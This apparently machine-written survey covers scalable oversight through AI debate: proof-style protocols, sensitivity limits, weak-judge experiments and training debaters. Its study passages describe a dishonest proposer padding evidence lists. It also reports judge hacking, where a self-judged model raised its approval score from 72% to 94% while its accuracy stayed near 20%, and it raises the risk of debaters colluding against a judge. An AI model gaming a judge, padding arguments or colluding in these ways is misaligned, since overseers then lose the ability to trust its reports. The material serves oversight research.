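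Guan and Hou conclude that models may not be able to learn by gradient descent from incentives that favour honesty at equilibrium. They call the failure structural rather than a result of the models' size. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because by their own account the small models, the shallow trees and the lack of any training signal for good decompositions probably all contributed. They also say in their abstract that the models came to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the prover hardly changed, so it can't have learned to exploit them much.

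The experiment appeared in June 2026, a month before the corrected theorem, but the correction makes little difference to what the results imply about the theorem. The theorem applies when provers can answer their own sub-claims, decompositions support the claim, and players are close to equilibrium. These models met none of those conditions, and the experiment included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. The results therefore don't contradict the theorem, but they show that setting up the game is not enough to get models to the equilibrium.

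Guan and Hou propose building up to the full game in stages. Developers would first make sure that the judging models give stable answers, then collect sub-claims that bear on the claims above them and train the estimator only on those. The prover would then train against this fixed estimator, and the two would train together only once that worked. Arguments with hidden flaws, which the protocol is designed to handle, would be introduced last.

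## When does checking a few sub-claims vouch for the whole argument?

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator must give a defensible probability for every sub-claim, and the best probabilities depend on which prover it faces. In 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that handles the same kind of argument without the critic needing an opinion about any sub-claim. The critic works out which combinations of wrong answers could make the conclusion wrong, then picks one answer at random to check.

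### A list of 66 studies

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that counts as effective if most studies support it. Suppose there are 99 studies, and a proposer lists 66 that it says are sound and favourable. If the drug doesn't meet the standard, at most 49 studies are sound and favourable, so at least 17 of the 66 don't belong on the list. A critic who picks one of the 66 at random has at least about a 26% chance of picking one of those 17, even without knowing anything about the drug.

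If the proposer lists only 50 studies, a single false entry makes the conclusion false, so the critic may have only a one-in-50 chance of finding it.

| Studies on the list | False entries needed for a false conclusion | Chance that one random check finds a false entry |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 11% |
| 60 | 11 | 18% |
| 66 | 17 | 26% |
| 75 | 26 | 35% |
| 99 | 50 | 51% |

Li and colleagues therefore let the critic win at once if the conclusion depends too delicately on single sub-claims:

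1. The proposer answers the question at the top of the tree.
2. The proposer breaks the claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true or false. Under the aggregation rule, these answers must lead to the answer that the proposer has already given, or the proposer loses.
3. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in these answers. If the sensitivity exceeds a limit that the developers set in advance, the proposer loses.
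4. Otherwise, the critic picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the proposer breaks that one down next.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge rules on the sub-claim that remains. The proposer wins if the ruling matches its answer.

With a limit of 4, a list of 66 studies just passes and a list of 65 fails.

### Measuring sensitivity

The calculation in step 3 gives the conclusion's fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims whose answers, if all of them were reversed, would reverse the conclusion. Any 17 of the 66 listed studies form a sensitive block, for example. The fractional block sensitivity is the solution to a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem:

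maximise the sum of the weights *w*_*B* over all sensitive blocks *B*, where

- every weight is at least 0
- for each sub-claim, the weights of the blocks that contain it add up to at most 1

The sensitivity is high if there are many separate ways to overturn the conclusion. If the conclusion requires all *n* sub-claims to be true and the proposer says they are, each sub-claim is a sensitive block by itself and can have a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is *n*.

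Every linear program has a dual with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives each sub-claim *i* a weight *t*_*i* of at least 0 and minimises the total weight, provided that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The critic picks each sub-claim with a probability equal to its share of the total. In the drug example, each of the 66 listed studies has a weight of 1/17, so the total is 66/17, or about 3.9.

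This works because, if the conclusion is false, correcting all the proposer's wrong answers would reverse it. The wrong answers therefore form a sensitive block, so their weights add up to at least 1. If the total weight of all the answers is at most ρ, the critic picks a wrong one with probability at least 1/ρ.

The weights need not be equal. Suppose a code change is safe if production runs the documented library and at least two of three tests pass, and the proposer says that all four sub-claims are true. The critic gives the library claim a weight of 1 and each test claim a weight of ½, so it picks the library claim 40% of the time and each test claim 20%. If the conclusion is false, either the library claim is false or at least two test claims are. Either way, the critic has at least a 40% chance of finding an error. If it picked evenly among the four, it would find a false library claim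 only 25% of the time.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this sensitivity equals the stability parameter ρ in prover-estimator debate. An estimator with mistaken beliefs assigns some probability to each possible set of wrong answers. If it gives each sub-claim at most probability *e* of being wrong, dividing the set probabilities by *e* produces weights that the linear program allows. The total weight of the sensitive blocks is then the probability of a wrong conclusion divided by *e*, and its largest possible value is ρ. So if small errors can't move the conclusion far, a random check has a good chance of finding an error.

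For an arbitrary aggregation rule, each extra sub-claim doubles the number of possible blocks, so solving the program could become impractical. A symmetrical rule such as "most must be true" avoids this because a simple formula gives the answer.

### Three levels of 99 sub-claims

Suppose that each study's soundness rests on 99 sub-claims, that each of those rests on 99 more, and that the sensitivity is 4 at every level. The tree then has 99³, or 970,299, leaves. If the proposer's top answer is false, the critic has at least a one in four chance of following a false answer at each level. The judge therefore has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching the lie in any given run.

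Winning a single run is weak evidence that an answer is right, since a liar may win 63 times out of 64. But an honest proposer wins every run if the judge makes no mistakes, so one loss is enough to reject the answer. Over 293 runs, a liar has a 99% chance of losing at least once, and the judge rules on at most 293 leaves, fewer than one in 3,000 of those in the tree. With six levels instead of three, the protocol needs about 19,000 runs for the same chance of catching a liar, while the tree has about 940 billion leaves.

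More runs are needed if the judge makes mistakes. If the judge is wrong about a random 2% of leaves, an honest proposer will almost certainly lose at least one of 293 runs. The developers would then have to distinguish an honest proposer, who loses 2% of runs, from a liar, who loses at least 3.5%. Doing this with 99% reliability takes about 2,500 runs.

Consistent mistakes can do less harm if they are few and the proposer can predict them. In the theory, the judge's answer to a leaf is correct by definition, so an honest proposer can state the answer the judge will give. If the proposer has more evidence than it needs, it will still reach the right conclusion.

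### Honesty against any opponent

Li and colleagues prove that an honest proposer wins against any critic if it can answer every sub-claim it presents and keep the sensitivity within the limit. They also prove that an honest critic catches a false answer from any proposer with probability at least 1/ρ^*d* in a tree of depth *d*. Unlike the estimator in prover-estimator debate, neither debater has to adapt to the opponent's strategy. The guarantee applies to each question, not just on average.

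Since a formula determines the critic's moves, an ordinary program could play the critic. Developers would not have to train an estimator, a task on which Guan and Hou's small models made little progress. They would still have to train the proposer, whose incentive to be honest is weak. In the three-level example, honesty might raise the proposer's chance of winning a run by only 1/64. The result is theoretical so far.

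The judge also has to confirm that the sub-claims, if true, are enough to establish the claim above them. If the proposer lists 99 studies but omits 60 unfavourable ones, the critic could check every entry on the list and find nothing wrong, although the conclusion is false. The theory also assumes that each sub-claim has one correct answer, so it does not protect against a proposer that changes the meaning of a word between rounds.

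### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues show that their protocol uses close to the fewest checks possible for any protocol that can only ask a human judge questions and read the answers. Their proof combines the judge and an honest critic into a single checker. This checker sees the whole tree in advance, can talk freely with the proposer and can choose each question after hearing the previous answers.

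Suppose every claim in a tree with *d* levels has a sensitivity of at least ρ, no two leaves ask the same question, and the checker asks *m* questions. For any checker, there is a set of leaves whose answers could be changed to reverse the top answer, and the checker has at most an *m*/ρ^*d* chance of asking about any of them. If it asks about none of them, it can't tell the original tree from the changed one. A checker that is right at least 99% of the time on both trees therefore needs at least 0.98ρ^*d* questions, which is 63 for three levels with a sensitivity of 4. The protocol uses 293, but both numbers grow in proportion to ρ^*d*.

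This lower bound is consistent with the earlier finding by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that a judge can settle a dispute about a million steps by reading 23 bits. The bound counts the critic's questions as well as the judge's, whereas in that finding the critic has unlimited computing power and finds the faulty step on its own. Doubly-efficient debate also reduces the judge's work by leaving the search to the critic. On the tree with 970,299 leaves, the judge would answer one question, but the critic might have to work through every leaf.

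The bound depends on treating human judgement as a black box. A 1992 theorem shows that, without this restriction, a single untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, with no critic. The verifier rewrites the computation as equations and tests them on numbers that the original computation never uses. This requires access to the computation's code, and nobody can read the code of human judgement or ask a person a question that lies partway between two real ones. Li and colleagues think it implausible that the method could work for people, though relaxing the black-box assumption less might help. They also suggest exploiting the critic's ability to solve the same problems as the proposer, which their protocol doesn't use.

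### A single untrusted model

Most debate protocols assume that one of the two models is honest and about as capable as its opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) drops that assumption and lets a weak verifier question a single untrusted prover.

Checking a few sub-claims can't vouch for every computation. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (2024) that no system of short proofs covers all computations that consult a random oracle, a black box whose answers follow no pattern. This holds even if the prover and verifier can interact and a cheating prover has limited computing power. If a result depends on every oracle answer being right, the verifier has to check them all.

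Chen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be robust, as the rewinding protocol does, with ε as the share of the oracle's answers that can change without affecting the result. A changed answer may lead the computation to ask different questions later, and the definition allows for this. Their most efficient protocol for such computations has four steps:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation, records every question and answer, and sends the verifier a cryptographic fingerprint of the record.
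2. The prover shows that it knows a record that matches the fingerprint and leads to the claimed result. An existing proof method does this without sending the whole record.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and asks to see them. The fingerprint stops the prover from changing them.
4. The verifier puts the same questions to the oracle and compares the answers.

If the claimed result is false, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong. With ε at 1%, the verifier asks 200 questions and has at most a 13% chance of missing every wrong answer. Asking 459 questions would reduce this to 1%, regardless of how many answers the record contains.

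This version is secure only against provers that can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give a version without cryptography, which needs more questions if later questions depend on earlier answers. Guan and colleagues have since made such proofs more efficient by rewinding the prover. Another version needs only one question and no robustness, but the oracle's answers must follow a low-degree polynomial. Two different such polynomials agree at very few points, so checking a random point almost always exposes a false one. The standard way to give a database this structure is to add extra values, but no one knows of such an extension for human judgement.

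Li and colleagues' protocol and Chen and colleagues' protocol suit different tasks. Chen and colleagues' verifier needs a complete description of the computation in advance, and the prover has to carry out all of it. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the proposer can invent the decomposition as it goes and expands only one branch per run. The critic's choice of what to check also reduces the number of checks needed. In the three-level tree of studies, a false conclusion requires at least 17³, or 4,913, wrong leaves, about 0.5% of the total. Finding one with 99% confidence would take about 900 checks if leaves were picked evenly at random, compared with 293 runs of Li and colleagues' protocol.

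Chen and colleagues argue that computations based on human judgement should be robust, because people make mistakes and a result means little if a few mistakes could change it. They suggest rephrasing questions or asking several people, but leave open how far this works. It helps with scattered mistakes, but much less with a deliberate lie. Suppose the answer to each of 100 questions must be yes, and a majority of 11 people decides each one. A lying prover has to falsify six of the 1,100 answers, or about 0.5%. With one person per question, it would have to falsify one of 100 answers, or 1%. Repetition therefore makes the lie slightly harder to find by random checks.

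### What the sensitivity limit excludes

Low-sensitivity arguments rest on many pieces of evidence, and a good share of it would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect to find such arguments in empirical science and law.

A long deduction fails if a single step is wrong, but it can still stay within the sensitivity limit in every round. A proposer can split a proof of about a million steps into halves, then quarters, and continue for 20 levels. Both halves must be correct at each level, so the sensitivity is only 2 and the proof always passes a limit of 4. But the critic has only about a one in a million chance of reaching a single false step. Catching it with 99% confidence would take nearly five million runs, which is more work than reading the whole proof. Barnes argued similarly, in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post, that what matters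 is how quickly exploring the tree produces evidence about who is lying.

The limit also excludes true conclusions that hold by a narrow margin. If 55 of the 99 studies are sound and favourable, the drug meets the standard, but an honest list of 55 has a sensitivity of about 9 and loses immediately. A proposer that adds 11 false entries to reach 66 would win a one-level debate five times out of six. Repeated runs would expose the padding, but training that rewarded each run separately would teach the proposer to pad its evidence. The guarantee that honesty is rewarded applies only where an honest argument can pass the sensitivity check.

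Rewriting a fragile argument doesn't easily solve the problem. Irving noted in the same discussion that mathematical encodings can spread any error over many places, which makes an argument stable. But the debaters would then face sub-claims they couldn't answer, so an honest proposer could no longer defend the argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and keep debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. This would work best if every important question divided cleanly into those two kinds, which they describe as an optimistic hope. The code change doesn't divide cleanly. A computer could check a proof that the function matches its specification, but whether the specification covers everything that could go wrong in production is a matter of judgement, and a single omission could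 leave a serious fault undetected.

Nobody knows how often useful questions have stable arguments. Jacob Pfau, who also commented on the post, proposed testing this with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could present another correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau chose these questions because they resemble requests for research advice, such as which experiment to run next. Pfau also said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like for them.

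## When does a debate help a weak judge pick out correct answers?

The theorems about debate show what an honest participant could achieve if the judge answers small questions correctly. Experiments can test how well real judges do. In the simplest kind, researchers choose questions with known answers, prompt existing language models to debate them, and count how often a weaker judge picks the right answer. The researchers don't train the debaters to win, so these experiments show whether a debate gives the judge useful information, but not what debaters would learn to do if their reward depended on the verdict.

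Whether debate helps also depends on what it is compared with. Some experiments compare it with having the judge answer alone. Others compare it with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent and sometimes takes questions from the judge.

### A text that only the debaters can read

Debate first showed clear gains when judges lacked the evidence. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges who had not read the stories chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that many of the mistakes in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote the passage that the other side left out.

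Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 48% when they saw only the question and the possible answers. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%.

A judge who can't see the story that a question is about gains from any relevant quotation, even if the argument around it is weak. This lack of information is easy to fix and may have little to do with the problem that debate is meant to solve. An engineer reviewing a large code change, for example, can read all of it and still be unable to tell whether it works.

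*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested weaker language models as judges, both on questions about a text hidden from them and on tasks where they could see everything, including mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Judges did better after debates than after consultancies. Compared with answering alone, debate helped judges when the text was hidden, but the results were mixed when they could see everything.

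### A consultant who has to lie

In all three experiments, the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50% of the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat. In 2024, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger proposed open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its own answer. If the model solves 74% of the problems, a judge who always believes it is right 74% of the time. A debate that leaves the judge 70% accurate would beat the 50% baseline but fall short of the 74% one.

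Both comparisons are reasonable. A consultant who must lie half the time represents a model that may be deceiving its users, while open consultancy is closer to how people use models now. But if debate does better than the first kind of consultancy, that doesn't show that a developer with a fairly reliable model should add a debate.

### Debates about code, logic and mathematics

The most detailed evidence on judges who can see everything comes from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* and a follow-up by the same researchers, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). The researchers compared debate with open consultancy and tested whether a weaker model could correctly label a stronger model's answer as right or wrong.

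The proposer solves a problem. The critic, a copy of the same model, examines the solution and agrees or disagrees with it. Both then make two rounds of speeches, and the judge gives a verdict on the solution. Consultancy is the same without the critic. Two shorter versions leave out the speeches. In one, the judge sees only the proposer's answer, and in the other, the judge also sees the critic's opening statement.

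The code tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, each with tests that determine whether a program is correct. The logic tasks were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. In all five pairings of debater and judge, the debater could solve more problems than the judge. The difference was largest between Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 62.5% of the logic puzzles, and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 12.5%.

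Elasky and colleagues measured the judge by macro-F1 rather than by the share of correct verdicts. They first calculate a score for each of the two labels, "correct" and "incorrect":

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score for each label, "correct" or "incorrect", combines precision, the share of answers given that label that deserve it, and recall, the share of answers deserving the label that receive it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, and it penalises a judge who approves everything. If 60.8% of the proposer's answers are right, such a judge is right 60.8% of the time but never identifies a wrong answer, so the F1 for "incorrect" is zero and macro-F1 is only 0.378.

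The table gives macro-F1 for each version, including the mathematics problems that Elasky and colleagues added in June 2026. The numbers in the Qwen and gpt-oss names are sizes in billions of parameters.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Answer only | Answer and one critique | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
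| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

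On the original code and logic tasks, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points (hundredths of macro-F1) in three pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the judge did better in consultancy when given a simpler prompt, and the gain from debate fell from 14 points to about seven. Elasky and colleagues treat the smaller figure as more reliable.

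In the three pairings that gained, the judge approved wrong answers less often, by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right answers about as often as before. Reducing wrong approvals is more useful for training than reducing wrong rejections, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. The critics gave judges something specific to check, such as an input on which a program failed, whereas a consultant's explanation made judges more likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong.

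In the mathematics rows, how much debate seems to help depends on what it is compared with. The gpt-oss judge scored six points higher after a debate than after a consultancy, but no higher than when it saw only the answer. The consultant had misled the judge, and the critic only brought its score back to the answer-only level. The smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, did worse on mathematics after a debate than with the answer alone. Compared with showing the judge only the answer, debate raised scores by 15 to 19 points in the three pairings that gained on code and logic, by five points for the larger Qwen pair on mathematics, and by at most one point anywhere else.

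### A critic worth listening to

Checking an answer was easier than finding one in all five pairings. Models that solved 60% to 74% of the problems could correctly classify 76% to 91% of the answers. Yet two of the pairings gained nothing from debate, so easier checking is not enough to make debate help.

Elasky and colleagues found that two other conditions separated the pairings that gained from those that didn't:

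- The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees the answer alone.
- The judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

When debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's own. Debate didn't help when the critic had little or no advantage over the judge. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better.

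To test the second condition, Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached a correct verdict and recorded how often it had worked through the problem itself. In the three pairings that gained, judges did so in 91% to 100% of debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and Qwen3-4B did so in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. The critic's presence apparently led these two judges to check less often.

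The same two of the five pairings failed both conditions, so the results can't show which condition matters more. The judges that gained may also have done so because they were more capable. Elasky and colleagues describe their explanation as a well-supported hypothesis rather than a law.

The follow-up casts some doubt on the second condition. The judge Qwen3.5-35B, which almost always worked through the code problems itself, had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. For the gpt-oss judge, which rarely checked, the figures were 0.903 and 0.564. Some of the drop is to be expected, since critics tend to make mistakes on harder problems. Even so, Elasky and colleagues think their judges were probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time, so a judge can apparently write out its own derivation and still end up repeating what the critic said.

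If so, these debates mostly passed the critic's opinion on to the judge. This is useful when the critic is more accurate than the judge and aims for the correct answer. It offers little protection against a deliberately misleading critic, and none of the critics in these experiments had an incentive to mislead.

### One critique did as well as a debate

Rebuttals did not help the judge. In the pairings that gained on code and logic, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. A developer who only wants to label answers can therefore generate an answer, ask for one critique and show both to the judge, which takes less computation than a full debate.

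In the theory, by contrast, debate gets its power from the later turns. These experiments did not require the debaters to use those turns to narrow the dispute. The critic could put its whole case into the opening statement, and the judge could accept it. The results are therefore better evidence about critiques than about following one branch of a long argument. Elasky and colleagues also point out that rebuttals might still be useful in training.

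A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments made a similar objection in the comments on the follow-up. The researcher argued that a critic that may agree with the proposer isn't an adversary, so the setup is closer to a grader with some extra help. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debates were not adversarial and said they planned to test both kinds.

The same commenter suspected that macro-F1 had exaggerated the gains. Macro-F1 favours judges who use both labels about equally often, and judges in consultancy tend to agree with the consultant. A judge who guessed at random could therefore score better in debate by approving fewer answers. In reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated what random judges would score if they approved answers as often as the real judges did. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the scores were 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy, so this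 effect explains about one of the 14 points. The share of correct verdicts also rose, by about 11 percentage points in both logic pairings and by 7.6 for the larger Qwen pair on code.

Two of the three researchers had reported mostly negative results a few months earlier. *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (Elasky and Nakasako, February 2026) found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Showing the judge only the answers worked as well as debate or consultancy, or better. When both participants were wrong, judges tended to endorse whatever sounded plausible, and debate transcripts strengthened this tendency.

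Before the later experiments, the researchers dropped several sets of problems because the answer keys were often wrong or the models already solved nearly everything. They also dropped a format in which both debaters proposed solutions, because neither had a reason to engage with the other's. These changes made an effect easier to find, so the positive results hold for a format and a set of tasks chosen after some trial and error.

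In every pairing, the critic and the judge also came from the same model family. Another commenter suggested that this might make the critic easier for the judge to follow, but that the two might also overlook the same mistakes.

### Pixels under rising pressure

A critic can also help by stopping the other side from exploiting the judge. Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits compared debate only with showing the judge randomly chosen pixels. A version of the experiment posted online in 2026 adds consultancy and varies how hard the agents try to win.

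The judge is a small neural network that sees four of the 36 squares of an image. In consultancy, an agent names what the image shows and chooses all four squares. In debate, an opponent chooses two of them to make the judge doubt the agent's answer. The experimenters recorded how often the agent's answer was correct, since a user would receive that answer. They used six sets of images, made up of three standard collections and an altered version of each that was harder for simple classifiers.

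To vary the pressure, the experimenters ranked the agent's options by how well they would persuade the judge, then had the agent pick at random from the top of the ranking. The pressure was greater when the agent had fewer top options to pick from. With no pressure, the agent chose squares at random, so it did best by naming the answer the judge would favour on average over all possible selections.

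As the pressure rose to its maximum, accuracy in consultancy fell on all six sets, by between 3.1 and 22.8 percentage points. The consultant could now find the rare squares that made a wrong answer look right, though it had learned nothing false about the images. In debate, accuracy at full pressure was between 4 points below and 1.8 points above its level with no pressure, and 4.8 to 22.9 points higher than in consultancy.

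However, debate never beat the agent with no pressure by more than 2.9 points. Averaging the weak judge's opinion over random squares would have worked almost as well without an opponent, so the opponent mainly prevented harm.

Even this advantage disappeared when the experimenters trained the judge on each method's selections. On the handwritten digits, a judge that also saw the agent's claim was right 94.4% of the time with consultancy and 94.1% with the best form of debate. Accuracy fell to about 89% when debates had four turns instead of two, and the experimenters found no clear explanation.

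These results may not carry over to arguments in words. Averaging works well here because a few random squares usually favour the true digit, but a judge would learn almost nothing from a few random lines of a long proof. The judge here also lacked evidence rather than time to think, whereas debate's theoretical advantage arises when the judge has limited computing power.

The experiment distinguishes the judge's accuracy from the agent's incentive to be right. When the opponent also had to name a digit and could name the same one as the agent, both often chose the right digit, and then neither had anything to gain from showing informative squares. A judge who couldn't see their claims was right only about 58% of the time, although the agent named the right digit in about nine images out of ten.

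Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that experiments on debate don't generalise to other methods of oversight. They propose measuring how much more an agent scores by telling the truth than by deceiving the judge. This measure is closer to what matters in training than the judge's accuracy is, because the model learns from its own score.

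### As the gap grows

A critic must be better than the judge to be useful, but a large gap between them can also be a problem. Engels and colleagues calculated success rates for a chain of overseers and found that they fell as the gap grew. Their debate results were based on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Two models argued for opposite answers before a weaker or stronger judge. More capable judges did better, but making the debaters more capable had little effect, presumably because a better liar also faced a better opponent.

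This seems to conflict with the findings of Elasky and colleagues, whose judges needed a critic with an advantage over them. But their critic could side with whichever answer it believed, so a weak judge did well by following it. On TruthfulQA, one debater always defended a wrong answer and was as capable as the one defending the right answer, so a judge could not choose between them by deferring to the more capable one. The judge has to understand enough of the arguments to see which is better, and this gets harder as the gap between the judge and the debaters grows.

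The judge may not need to improve as fast as the debaters. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, judges became more accurate as the debaters became stronger, which suggests that the extra ability helped honest debaters more than dishonest ones. Engels and colleagues assumed that the debaters would genuinely oppose each other, but two capable models that cooperated against the judge could do much more damage.

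### Judges who already have an opinion

Michael and colleagues' judges had no strong views about the stories, but people do have strong views on many important questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs and had them judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Some talked to two AI advisers who argued opposite sides, and others talked to a single adviser.

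Debate improved accuracy by 4% to 10% compared with consultancy. On claims about COVID-19, the gain reached 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs, whose general view was already right, but was only 4.7% for sceptics. Language models told to play people with such beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 59.8% for models without a persona.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then each argued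 for one of the statements in three short turns.

Human judges picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. In consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The improvement in debate is real but modest, since guessing would give 50%. The debate group also started about ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. When Carro and colleagues asked judges about a statement related to the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which was not statistically significant.

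Model judges gained much less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79%, though this could also be chance. This may be partly because these models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from a debate and many chances to be talked out of a correct belief. The human judges were in the opposite position. But in the COVID-19 and climate study, model judges without a persona were right less than 60% of the time even after the advisers had spoken, so prior knowledge can't explain every difference between human and model judges.

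Carro and colleagues also tried panels of three to seven judges. A weighted vote raised the accuracy of human panels from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for people in any version. No way of combining model judges significantly improved accuracy. When copies of one model discussed the case as a panel, a judge who was alone in having the right answer gave it up more often than a judge who was alone in having the wrong one, even when the judge with the right answer was more confident. In panels of different models, judges who were alone in having the wrong answer gave it up more often.

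## What happens to the scores when models are trained to raise them?

Most of the debaters in those experiments were not rewarded for winning. A model trained on a judge's verdicts learns to write whatever the judge approves, and a judge that was fairly reliable at the start may become much less reliable. In judge hacking, the score rises while the judge's verdicts agree less often with the truth. Researchers can measure that agreement only on problems with known answers.

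### An accuracy of 20% and a score of 94%

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured an extreme case with no critic. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered school mathematics problems in a format that left no room for reasoning, which was meant to keep accuracy low. It then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and training made it more likely to give the kinds of answers it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were right stayed at about 20%.

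How far a score can drift from the truth depends on how many answers are wrong. If a share *a* of the answers is right, and the judge accepts a share *f* of the wrong ones and rejects a share *m* of the right ones, the score exceeds the accuracy by

(1 − *a*)*f* − *am*

The gap between how accurate a model looks and how accurate it is cannot exceed 1 − *a*, where *a* is its actual accuracy. A model that is right 20% of the time can therefore look up to 80 percentage points better than it is, and one that is right 90% of the time can look at most 10 points better. When Zhou let the models reason before answering, they were right 76% to 88% of the time and the gap shrank to between 9 and 13 points.

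Judges not used in the training also accepted more of the model's wrong answers afterwards. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 48% of them before training and 57% after, and Gemma 3 12B's rate rose from 76% to 92%. Even when three judges from different model families all had to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%.

Making the judge commit to its own answer first cut the share of wrong answers it accepted to 1.2%, compared with 72% when it was only told to recompute the answer. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so it can't accept wrong answers more often than it fails to solve the problem. However, debate is meant for judges that can't solve the problem themselves, and with this defence they would reject most of the right answers too.

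### Debaters that learned to quote

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to train debaters successfully, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They used questions about stories that the judge could not read. An earlier attempt by Anthropic (2023) had not made judges significantly more accurate.

Arnesen and colleagues trained two copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one, in two speeches each. The reward for each speech was the confidence the judge was expected to have in the speaker's answer at the end of the debate. As the debaters got better at winning, the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, although the reward did not favour accuracy. When the researchers instead trained consultants to persuade the same judge without an opponent, its accuracy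 did not improve.

After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before. The consultants quoted less, and 98% of the quotations in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. The debaters' success also carried over far better than the consultants' to another judge, GPT-4o, so the consultants had apparently learned what worked on one particular judge.

Rebuttals added little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate, 75% after reading two consultants who argued opposite sides without seeing each other's speeches, and 68% after reading a single consultant. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from showing the judge evidence for both answers, which matters most when the judge can't read the story.

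### Putting a critic into the training

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported an experiment in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both proposer and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge could solve about two thirds of them alone. The proposer at first solved slightly fewer but soon overtook the judge.

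Each round of training worked like this:

1. The proposer reasons in private and then writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the solution, also reasons in private, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times independently.
4. The proposer's reward *r* is the share of the eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*.

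If six of the eight verdicts favour the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Kenton and colleagues compared this method with training that had no critic and with training that rewarded the proposer for matching the known answer.

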